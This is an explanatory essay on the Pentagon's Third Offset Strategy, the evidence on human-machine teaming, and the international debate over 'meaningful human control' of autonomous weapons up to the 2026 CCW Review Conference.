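These systems find patterns in more data than analysts can read, or react to an attack faster than a person can. As an example of the first use, Work cited a programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that sorted satellite data and directed human analysts to what deserved a closer look. In Silicon Valley he had also seen software that searched public posts about Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile shot down over Ukraine in 2014. It assembled pictures of the airliner taking off, a Russian missile launcher near the scene, a smoke trail rising from the same spot, and the launcher leaving, but an analyst still has to decide what such a sequence proves.

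People keep much less control in cases that require fast reactions. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where incoming rockets will land and does not fire at those heading for empty ground. Work said that the machine makes those decisions. He also described two DARPA programmes for electronic warfare, ARC and BLADE. Under the old procedure, the crew of a jamming aircraft would record an unfamiliar signal, and specialists would devise a response for a later flight. A learning system would work out the response during the same mission. People contribute beforehand by building the system, setting its limits and deciding to switch it on.

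#### Human-machine collaboration

Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* quotes Work's definition: using a computer's "tactical acuity" to help a person make a better decision. The machine gathers and presents the information, and the person chooses. His example was the F-35, which he called a flying sensor computer. It collects data from its surroundings, correlates and analyses it, and displays the result on the pilot's helmet. Work was confident this would make the aircraft a war-winner even though it could not out-turn an older F-16.

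A display of this kind addresses the complaint Admiral Crowe made after the Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. It helps less with the problem Patriot crews had in 2003. If the software mislabels an aircraft, the pilot sees a clear but wrong picture and may have little to check it against.

#### Assisted human operations

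Here the equipment helps with a physical or practical task, but the person still does the task and makes the decision, as when a car warns a driver who drifts out of lane. Work mentioned wearable electronics, head-up displays for infantry, "combat apps" and perhaps exoskeletons. In September 2016 he extended the idea to connecting every pilot, soldier, sailor and marine to the battle network, according to *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016).

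Work distinguished assisted operations from *enhanced* human operations, which would alter a person's abilities. He said that America's adversaries were pursuing enhancement, that this frightened the Pentagon, and that the United States would have to hold a much broader debate before following them. One of his examples of assisted operations, a DARPA programme to automate enough of a cockpit to reduce the number of crew, fits that category badly because it would replace one pilot as well as assist the other.

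#### Combat teaming

In some human-machine teams, crewed and uncrewed systems carry out an operation together. The Army designed its Apache attack helicopter to work with the Gray Eagle drone, and the Navy paired the P-8, a crewed maritime patrol aircraft, with the Triton, a long-endurance surveillance drone. The drone extends what the crew can see, and the crew directs the mission and decides on any attack.

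Work expected these teams to become much larger. In *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War* (Pellerin, 2016), he describes the Loyal Wingman, an Air Force concept in which an unmanned F-16 would fly with an F-35. He also describes large underwater drones that release smaller ones, and a single mission commander directing a whole swarm, where each drone had previously needed several operators.

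He gave reporters a more revealing example, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*. Paul Kaminski, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, had suggested to him that a fighter pilot could command four uncrewed wingmen by turning six knobs, each standing for an instruction. One instruction was to scan a sector and launch if no friendly identification signal came back. The pilot would choose an area and a rule, and the drone would find the target. That drone sounds like an autonomous weapon system under Directive 3000.09, whatever the arrangement is called. A missing identification signal is also poor evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since the crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had queried it and got no answer.

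#### Networked semi-autonomous weapons

The machine in this block is the munition and the network that connects it to others. The Pentagon was modifying its Small Diameter Bomb to navigate without GPS, which an enemy can jam, and hardening new weapons against cyber attack.

Work described how a network of such weapons might learn during a battle. In his example, American forces fire seven missiles at a group of enemy ships. One flies high, observes how the ships defend themselves, and reports something that is not in its library. A learning machine proposes a response, the mission commander adjusts the plan for the next salvo, and a command changes the software of the next seven missiles before launch. The commander still chooses the target and decides whether to change tactics. Work acknowledged considerable scepticism inside the department about whether anyone could protect such a network.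 The example also conflicts with the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, which require developers to check a weapon again after changing its software, because it leaves almost no time for those checks.

He also used the terms "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" loosely, although the directive treats the two kinds of weapon very differently. In the December 2015 speech he introduced this block as "network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons", then called it "autonomous weapons" when he summed up. A month earlier he had used only the second term.

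### Augmenting people and replacing them

In November 2015, Work complained of an "AI bias" among people working on the subject, which Breaking Defense understood as a preference for replacing humans over augmenting them. An augmenting machine gives a person better information or more reach but leaves the decision to that person, while a replacement makes the decision itself.

He had two arguments for augmentation. The first was that the enemy thinks and keeps changing strategy, while automated systems use algorithms based on old data. The second was that people are harder to copy than software. Scharre, who had worked with Work's circle at CNAS, told Breaking Defense that anyone can copy code endlessly, but that a combination of good people, training, doctrine and experimentation is difficult to reproduce. Work liked to cite 1940, when France had more and better-armoured tanks than Germany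 but no idea how to use them for rapid manoeuvre. But Scharre also said that if people were America's main advantage, its institutions were its main disadvantage, because the Pentagon's bureaucracy moved so slowly.

Work's own examples fit the distinction less neatly. The automated cockpit replaces a crew member. He also wanted a robot, within ten years, to be first through any breach, replacing the soldier in the most dangerous position. In both cases a machine takes over one person's task to make someone else more effective. Work seems to have cared about the narrower question of who decides to kill.

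Work repeatedly insisted that humans would control the use of lethal force. In Brussels he said that humans would always make decisions on lethal force, "period. End of story." At a Washington forum in March 2016 he said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine. In May he compared his idea to Iron Man, in which a man controls a suit that makes him more powerful, and contrasted it with the *Terminator* films' killer robots. At an Air Force conference that September, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said that the aim was to enhance and accelerate human control of forces.

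With each promise, he made an exception for tasks that humans would be too slow to do, but the tasks he named varied. In March he named cyber and electronic warfare, and in Brussels he named missile defence, because nobody could sort out 60 incoming missiles in time. He said the human would still "make the decision" in missile defence, but he seems to have meant the earlier decision to turn on a system that then does what people have programmed it to do.

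Work's statements were stricter than Directive 3000.09, which let officials approve weapons that select their own targets. His promise reflected only the intentions of the leaders at the time, and their successors were free to drop it. His exception also differed from the directive's. The directive exempted defensive weapons according to what they protect and what they shoot at, while Work's exception depended on whether events move faster than humans can react, so it covers more cases as missiles get faster. Work said the time available to air defences was "steadily shrinking".

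Work worried that rivals would delegate more to machines. The Daily Herald reports his view that authoritarian governments might find independent weapons attractive because they concentrate the power to act in a few leaders' hands. He said the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" the issue. In a longer version of the argument, Work said such governments see people as the weak link and tend towards complete automation. He cited Soviet plans for a fully automated strike network and a prediction by Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of the general staff, that a wholly robotic unit might soon conduct operations independently.

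Work offered this as a hypothesis, and a Soviet plan and a general's prediction are weak evidence for a claim about authoritarian states as a whole. He also concluded from it that Americans accustomed to taking the initiative would beat forces that distrusted their own people. This follows only if the human's contribution outweighs the delay human involvement causes. If the automated side wins because it is faster, the United States will be under pressure to copy it. The *Spring 2016 Industry Study* (2016) from the Eisenhower School, a Pentagon college, already suggested that refusing to use the full capabilities of autonomy might one day seem unethical.

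Work also recognised a danger in the machines themselves. He told Breaking Defense (2017) that nobody had yet connected enough narrow AI systems, each built for one purpose, to see how they would interact. He thought the Pentagon's slow operational testing, which many reformers saw as an obstacle to innovation, could be part of the answer.

### The centaur argument

Work used chess to show that a person with a machine beats either one alone. IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Work thought a later event mattered more. In 2005 two amateurs with three personal computers beat grandmasters and powerful machines to win a $20,000 "freestyle" tournament, which any mixture of people and software could enter. Players call such a partnership a centaur, after the mythical half-human, half-horse creature. The software analyses possible moves and the human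 chooses which to play.

The tournament happened much as Work described it. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributed the victory of Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen to their skill in managing their computers. He concluded that weak players with ordinary machines and a good process could beat both a strong computer and strong players who used their computers less well. Kasparov's lesson is narrower than Work's because it makes the result depend on the process. The grandmasters who lost with machines were also part of human-machine teams.

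In London in September 2015, Work said that human-machine teams beat both humans and machines "70 percent of the time", according to Defense News, but he gave no source. Some better evidence was available at the time. Kelly (2014) reported in *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World* that centaurs, or human-machine teams, won 53 games in a freestyle chess event that year and unaided engines won 42, a modest lead for the centaurs.

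The lead did not last. In December 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself. It won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish, one of the best engines, and drew the other 72. Neither side had a human partner, so the match does not show what one would have added, but it does show how much stronger engines had become on their own. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines and take days over a move, top-level games now nearly always end in draws. People are now so much weaker than the software that overruling it is usually a mistake.

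The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for a human supervisor to improve its results. Suppose a machine makes 90 of 100 decisions correctly and a supervisor catches half of its ten errors. The team gains five correct decisions. But if the supervisor also wrongly overrules six per cent of the 90 correct decisions, the team loses slightly more than five and does slightly worse than the machine alone. If the machine gets 99 right, catching half of its errors adds half a correct decision on average, and wrongly overruling one correct decision loses twice as much.

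In Brussels in 2016, Work cited AlphaGo as proof of how fast AI was advancing. The DeepMind program had just beaten a champion at the board game Go in four games out of five, playing without a human partner.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

The largest test of the general claim comes from outside the military. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, and the review compared the combination with whichever did better alone. This is a demanding test and the right one for Work's claim, because a team that does better than an unaided person but worse than the AI alone would have done better without the person.

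On average, combinations of humans and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which statisticians would usually call small. The combinations beat people working alone by a clear margin, but on average people did not improve the AI's results enough to justify overruling it.

For weapons, the variation between tasks matters more than the average. Teaming lowered performance on tasks that involved deciding between options. Teams did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text, though only about a tenth of the comparisons were of that kind. Teaming also tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people alone got 81 per cent right, the AI alone 73 per cent, and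 the two together 90 per cent. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55 per cent, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People apparently need to be good at a task to tell when to trust the machine.

Newer results from medicine are mixed but still do not support the general claim. *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) tested 92 doctors on difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested 1,298 members of the public on medical scenarios. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. Much of that knowledge was lost in the exchange with users, who named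 one in less than 35 per cent of cases, no better than a control group.

The Pentagon has had encouraging results of its own, but they don't show whether human-machine teams outperform AI alone. Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) reports Work's account of a war game in which junior officers with AI beat veterans without it. Axios took this as a sign that people and machines together can outperform either alone. But no side in the game, as Axios describes it, consisted of AI alone. The result shows only that AI helped people, which agrees with the 2024 review but leaves the other half of the centaur argument untested.

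### War is not a closed game

The best reply on Work's behalf is that chess and most laboratory tasks are poor models of war. In chess both players see the whole board, the rules never change and everyone agrees on who has won. A program can play millions of practice games under the same conditions as the real one. A commander sees only part of the battlefield, through sensors that the enemy is trying to deceive, and may be pursuing conflicting political aims. Great-power wars are also rare, so a machine would have little data to learn from. Work made this point briefly in his remark about old data and a thinking adversary.

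The Patriot accidents support the case for human-machine teams. The computer mistook a Tornado jet for a missile after comparing it with a worldwide catalogue that did not suit the war in Iraq, and someone who knew what was flying that day might have seen the mistake. The 2024 review is also weaker evidence against Work's view than its average result suggests, because human-machine combinations improved performance where people had knowledge the machine lacked. A new enemy tactic, or a civilian convoy on a road that armour normally uses, could well be such a case. Few of the experiments in the review resembled combat, and the AI systems they tested are now several years old.

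But whether the reply holds depends on the task. War contains many smaller problems that look like closed games, such as calculating where a rocket will land, and Work had already assigned most of those to machines. The reply also doesn't show that people handle surprise well. The Vincennes crew had accurate data about an airliner but reported a diving fighter. To correct a machine, a person also needs time to object and information that did not come from the machine. Axios raised the problem of time in 2021, asking how free commanders would be to reject AI recommendations in a war fought at machine speed.

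Part of the case for human control doesn't depend on performance. People may want a human to decide whether to kill because someone must answer for the decision, even if a machine would make slightly fewer mistakes. Robert Work believed in that principle, but he also promised that human-machine teams would fight better, so he never had to say how much military advantage he would give up for it. The evidence since then suggests that human control and better performance don't always go together.

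### Money, the label and the allies

In 2014 Hagel said he expected the initiative to affect the budget more as it matured, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative*. Ben FitzGerald of CNAS wondered at the time whether the initiative would replace the next crewed fighter with uncrewed aircraft or just add a few more small drones. A year later Work told an audience in California that the Defense Department would have about $14 billion less in fiscal year 2017, so it would move more slowly than he wanted and do more demonstrations than purchases.

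In December 2015 Work forecast between $12 billion and $15 billion for war games, experiments and demonstrations. The budget request sent to Congress two months later included about $3.6 billion for the Third Offset in fiscal year 2017 and about $18 billion over five years. Work had said his forecast was for "the '17 budget", but it makes more sense as a five-year total. The $3.6 billion was about 0.6 per cent of the roughly $583 billion the Pentagon requested that year. Brookings dated the strategy's official launch to this request, more than a year after Hagel's speech.

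The spending was small partly by design. Work wanted to give the next administration tested options, and he observed that earlier periods of military innovation had also begun when budgets were low. Much of the technology was coming from commercial companies in any case, so the Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley and began investing through In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' venture capital firm. But rivals could also buy or copy commercial technology, and Work did not expect the decades of advantage that the second offset had brought. He expected "fast followers" and hoped the United States would stay ahead of them.

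Work also knew that an offset has to outlive the people who start it. He said in 2015 that this one would have failed if history remembered it as "Bob Work's Third Offset Strategy". He stayed on under President Trump's first defense secretary, Jim Mattis, until July 2017, and in April of that year he set up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. The name "Third Offset" largely disappeared when he left. The public summary of Mattis's National Defense Strategy, published in January 2018, does not use the term, but it puts competition with China and Russia first and commits the department to broad investment in autonomy, AI and machine learning. The new leadership had kept the diagnosis and much of the technology, but gave less prominence to the explicit theory about people and machines.

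Work had been presenting that theory to allies from the start. In London he argued that large units had become too vulnerable to guided weapons and would have to split into smaller ones that still fought together. According to Defense News, he thought Britain could join American forces in the most demanding operations, while other allies might contribute cheaper technology or new tactics. In Brussels he proposed a network of artillery, rockets and missiles that any NATO soldier could call on for fire.

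Britain took up the human side of the idea most directly. In May 2018 the Ministry of Defence's concepts and doctrine centre published *Human-Machine Teaming*, a joint concept note on robotics and AI. It argued that advantage would go to the forces that integrated people and machines most effectively, not necessarily those with the best technology, the same lesson that Work had drawn from the tanks of 1940. The note was meant to guide thinking and later doctrine, and did not commit British forces to buying any particular system.

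## How "meaningful human control" has been defined, 2013–2026

While Robert Work was promising that humans would always make decisions on lethal force, diplomats in Geneva were arguing about what such a promise would have to include. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Many governments that wanted new rules on autonomous weapons asked for "meaningful human control". American officials preferred the phrase in Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

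### Article 36's phrase

Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the treaty clause that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. In early 2013, British ministers said that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. That April, in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, the group pointed out that nobody had explained what this control involved, and called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

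The word "meaningful" rules out a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and "individual attacks" rules out a general who oversees a campaign without considering particular strikes. International humanitarian law, the law of war, requires the people who plan an attack to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the likely civilian harm and take precautions. If one order could send a machine to strike many times over a wide area, lawyers might treat the whole operation as a single attack, in which case nobody would carry out those duties for each strike.

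Article 36 gave the phrase some content in a memorandum for CCW delegates in November 2013, which listed three elements:

- *Information.* The operator and planners need to know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects and why a specific object has come up as a target.
- *Action.* A person must take a positive step to start the attack.
- *Accountability.* Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

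Heather Roff and Richard Moyes added to the list in a 2016 briefing for the group, writing that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people should be able to intervene in time. They did not insist on the word "meaningful" and thought another adjective might do as well.

No version of the list sets a threshold. This helped the phrase spread, because a government could endorse it without giving up any weapon, but it also gave opponents an argument. In 2025 American diplomats said that states understood "meaningful human control" and related terms differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

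The group later focused on what makes these weapons unusual. In comments on a CCW draft, Article 36 (2024) endorsed a description in which the weapon matches its sensor readings to a general "target profile", so the user does not choose or know the specific target or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. The group also wanted the rules to cover weapons that need only nominal human input after activation, so that manufacturers could not avoid the rules by adding a button that someone always presses.

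### Definitions from practice, philosophy and the Red Cross

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a primer for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre started from existing weapons. They argued that a standard most past weapons would fail is not a sensible test for new ones. Bomber crews in the Second World War often could not tell which building they would hit, and pilots cannot call back many homing missiles after launch. Horowitz and Scharre's definition requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the action is lawful, and that designers, testers and trainers have done enough to give operators effective control.

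This definition attaches control to the decision to use a weapon, which may come well before anyone knows which object the weapon will hit. It also counts testing and training done years earlier. The method has a weakness, since existing practice includes bad practice. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado made a conscious decision with a tested weapon, but they would have failed the definition's requirements for information and, arguably, training.

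In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what would make a person responsible for what a machine does. They adapted a theory of free will in which people control their actions when their decisions respond to reasons, and set two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, *tracing*, requires that each outcome be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use the system, and who understood both what it could do and that others could rightly hold them responsible.

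Having a person in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition. An officer who approves every target without understanding the software fails the tracing condition. A weapon that reliably breaks off its attack when civilians appear may track its commander's reasons better than a simpler one steered by hand. But an inspector would struggle to measure either condition. Reasons may also conflict, as when a commander wants speed and the law requires caution, and the conditions don't settle which reasons the system should track.

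The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, expressed control as limits that planners can write into an order. In its 2021 position, it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, how long and where they operate, and the scale of their use. It also proposed allowing them only where no civilians are present and requiring human supervisors who can intervene and switch them off in time.

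The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the reasons for two of these rules. Soldiers may be wounded or surrendering, and it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine that targets people would not risk attacking someone the law protects. Such weapons could also spread to police forces and criminals. The only objects the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to target are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops and stops being one when they get off. A tank's status rarely changes, so a decision made at launch is more likely to still be valid when the weapon strikes.

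### The American, British and Chinese formulas

The United States set out its objection in a paper to the CCW experts in August 2018. It argued that the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Human judgment over force does not require manual control of the weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also explains in its summary of US policy.

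The paper argued that more human control over a weapon does not always mean more human judgment. An operator could control every part of a weapon but approve its recommended strikes by reflex, exercising almost no judgment. Automation can also bring the result closer to what people intended. A guided bomb that corrects its own course may hit the chosen building where a crew steering by eye would hit the one next to it. In such cases, insisting on manual control would increase accidental harm.

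This is a strong argument against equating human control with manual operation, but few of the definitions above do that. It deals less well with two other problems. A commander forms an intention at launch but might want something different by the time the weapon finds a target. The intention can also be very broad. If the order is to destroy any radar in a valley, every radar the weapon hits is an intended target, however little anyone knew about it.

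Britain's position has changed more. A 2017 doctrine manual reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent. No weapon could do this, so promising not to own autonomous weapons did not require Britain to give any up. The following year, its paper to the CCW experts placed human control at a series of "touchpoints" through a weapon's life, from policy and design to testing, training and mission planning. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence opposed systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. This wording keeps "meaningful" from the campaigners' phrase but replaces "control" with the weaker "involvement", and spreads that involvement over years.

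China's 2018 paper gave a very narrow definition of the weapons to be restricted. A weapon would have to be lethal, act without human control throughout the task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and learn from its surroundings in ways that exceeded human expectations. Hardly any military would want a weapon with all five features. Another Chinese paper, in 2022, called such weapons unacceptable and described acceptable ones as always under human control, which meant, among other things, that people could suspend them at any time.

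### A radar hunter over 400 square kilometres

An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a commander knows that an enemy is moving air-defence radars around within a 20-by-20-kilometre square. A crew releases one Harpy-type munition over the area. The munition searches for up to two hours for a signal that matches its library of radar signals, dives on the first match, and destroys itself if it finds none. It has no camera or radio link, so nobody can supervise it or call it back.

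The square covers 400 square kilometres, nearly four times the area of Paris. A vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can cross it in half an hour. The commander's knowledge of where the radars and civilians are may therefore be accurate at launch but out of date well before the munition strikes.

| Standard | Result for this munition | What the standard leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Permitted if it passes senior review | Whether this area and time leave an "appropriate" level of judgment |
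| Article 36's elements of 2013 | Probably forbidden, because nobody knows why the weapon picked that particular radar | Whether the whole flight counts as one attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Permitted if the crew know enough about the square and the weapon | How long their knowledge stays good |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes on tracing if a commander understood the weapon; doubtful on tracking | Whether limits set by planners can make up for what the weapon cannot sense |
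| ICRC, 2021 position | Permitted only against military radars, and forbidden here because nobody can supervise the weapon or switch it off | The maximum area and duration for a weapon that people can supervise |
| US paper of 2018 | Permitted if it reliably carries out the commander's intent | How broad that intent may be |
| British formula of 2022 | Permitted if human involvement suits the context | What this context demands |
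| Chinese papers of 2018 and 2022 | Not forbidden, because the munition does not learn or attack regardless of target | What to do with a weapon that is not "unacceptable" but that people cannot suspend |

Most of the disagreement arises because some definitions treat the launch as the moment of decision, while others look ahead to the strike. The American paper and Horowitz and Scharre's definition mainly require good decisions before launch. Article 36's elements require information about the particular object under attack, and the crew had none when they acted.

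The international lawyer Sari (2026) offers a legal version of the second view. He divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and singling out the specific object. For the radar-hunting munition, a lawyer can decide before launch that radars of a certain model are military objectives, and engineers can measure how often the signal library misidentifies the model. But only the munition singles out a particular radar, perhaps 90 minutes later. Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet the duty when activating an autonomous weapon, because the duty concerns the object actually selected.

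Horowitz described to Schneider a case in which the radar is on the roof of a school. A military radar there is still a military objective by nature, so the ICRC's limit on target types would not protect the school, though its demand for an area without civilians might. The munition senses radio signals and cannot detect children, so it cannot track the strongest reason against the attack. Under the American standard, the strike may be exactly what the commander ordered, although the law would still have required the commander to consider civilian harm before launch.

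Shrinking the square to two kilometres a side and the flight to ten minutes changes the assessment under several standards. The crew could survey the whole area just before launch, and little would move before impact. The weapon would be no more capable, but it would have fewer situations to handle. Horowitz and Scharre's information requirement becomes easier to meet, and even Article 36 might accept the flight as one attack with adequate information. A radio link and a camera would help further if somebody had time to use them.

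### How the experts' text changed

The CCW's parties began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the experts adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans cannot pass responsibility to machines. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel chiefly responsible. It counted 40 countries in favour of new law, including China, which supported a ban on using the weapons but not on developing or building them. An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct won little support.

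In 2023 the parties told the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let governments discuss the content of rules for three years without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected the proposals in a "rolling text" and revised it after each round.

The clause on control became weaker along the way. The draft of November 2024 contained a ban on using autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The version of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dropped the ban. It described such judgment and control as "needed" to keep the use of the weapons lawful and listed measures by which states "should" ensure it:

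- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- effects that users can anticipate and control, with limits on types of target, duration, area and the number of engagements;
- no significant change to the mission by the machine without human intervention, including through learning in real time;
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction or self-deactivation;
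- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

These measures resemble the ICRC's limits, but the draft contained no numbers. It would have allowed the radar hunter to operate over its 400 square kilometres if the crew could adequately anticipate and control the effects. A self-destruct timer would have satisfied the clause on deactivation, even without a radio link. But a separate clause prohibited use where the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires, so a crew that did not know about the civilians in the square could not have relied on the timer alone.

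Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for the ban to return. It would accept either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control", so by then the campaigners cared more about the prohibition than about their original phrase. The group also objected that the December draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users. The chair put such a requirement into the July 2026 draft, and the experts removed it again in September.

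At the March 2026 session the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). "Care" and "good faith" describe a person's conduct, so a commander could show both and still release a weapon that nobody could stop. The delegation argued that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, that fixed standards would hinder forces whose enemies accept none, and that commanders remain accountable in any case. That week the number of states ready to negotiate from the draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70, as a group of African states and others joined the call, according to the peace organisation WILPF.

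#### Whose control?

Delegates at the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, spent much of their time on word order. The chair proposed changing the July draft's "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", which allows "control" to include limits not exercised by a person, such as a software boundary that the weapon cannot cross. In the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate says that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls the law may require, and that people must supply the judgment. Israel also supported the change, because it thought the old phrase could imply continuous human control while the weapon was operating. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both "control" and "judgment".

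Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Its delegate said that nobody could do this against missiles arriving within seconds, and that the demand contradicted the idea of autonomy. The objection is sound for ship and base defences. With a munition that circles for two hours, however, people have plenty of time to change their minds but lack a radio link to it.

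The ICRC partly agreed with the sceptics. Its delegate told the session that the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct human control over the weapon itself. This is fairly close to the American concern with carrying out a commander's intent. But the ICRC regarded the listed measures as a minimum that every user must meet, though it accepted that the draft set no maximum area or time. Canada did not think the measures were cumulative obligations, and Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

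The experts adopted their report by consensus on the night of 4 September. The chair later described its central clause as requiring control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The experts had removed references to design and development and to ethical considerations, as well as the four requirements, including the one on predictability. Human Rights Watch still considered the result a sufficient basis for a treaty.

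The definition of the weapons was clearer. Before adoption, the chair stated for the record how the experts understood "specific group of targets", a phrase very close to the one in Directive 3000.09. According to the United Nations transcript, it means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a class is still a lethal autonomous weapon. The definition therefore covers the radar hunter, but Tan's drone swarm, sent after a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives, is still a borderline case.

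Governments could join the consensus without accepting a new standard. Türkiye joined but put on record its understanding that "control and human judgment" added nothing to existing law, did not require constant control over a weapon, and should not lead to a treaty.

### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The previous year's General Assembly resolution had only asked the experts to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". Such resolutions are not binding. The committee votes by majority, so opponents could not block this one as they could in the CCW.

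The figure of 163 also overstates support for a treaty, because an instrument need not be binding. In early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that backed negotiations on binding rules. Of these, 70 were CCW parties, a majority of the 128. By the Review Conference, press reports put the number of states in favour of binding rules at about 100.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the positions that the main governments had set out at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia said that human control was important for obeying the law but that each state should choose its forms and methods. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group of experts to remain a forum for discussion. Russia accepted the words "human control" more readily than the United States did, but it opposed any outside test of them.

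China welcomed the report, supported the continued development of rules and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. According to the Swedish research institute SIPRI, China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted in 2025 on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition. Britain wanted a new mandate that preserved the consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had made late changes, some of them fundamental, but argued that the surviving text should become the basis of a treaty because more discussion would not settle the remaining issues. It then joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing that the conference launch negotiations.

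The conference ended after five days, in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Rather than accept the seven states' proposal, the parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, which could be a binding protocol, and recommend its legal nature, according to Anews. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The agreed verb was "elaborate" according to an Associated Press report published by WFTV as *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, and "develop" according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. "Develop" is probably a translation of the French *élaborer*.

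Accounts of who prevented a stronger result also differ. RTS named the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, added Israel. A Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) named only the United States, "among others". The Associated Press reported that campaigners mainly blamed Russia for obstruction during the week, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) said several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected over procedure. These reports can all be correct if several states opposed a treaty and Russia also slowed the proceedings. They do not establish that any one state would have blocked the mandate alone.

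Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that existing humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, so the dispute is over additional rules. The experts have until 2028 to propose them, and because the CCW still works by consensus, any party that opposed a binding text in 2026 can block one then.

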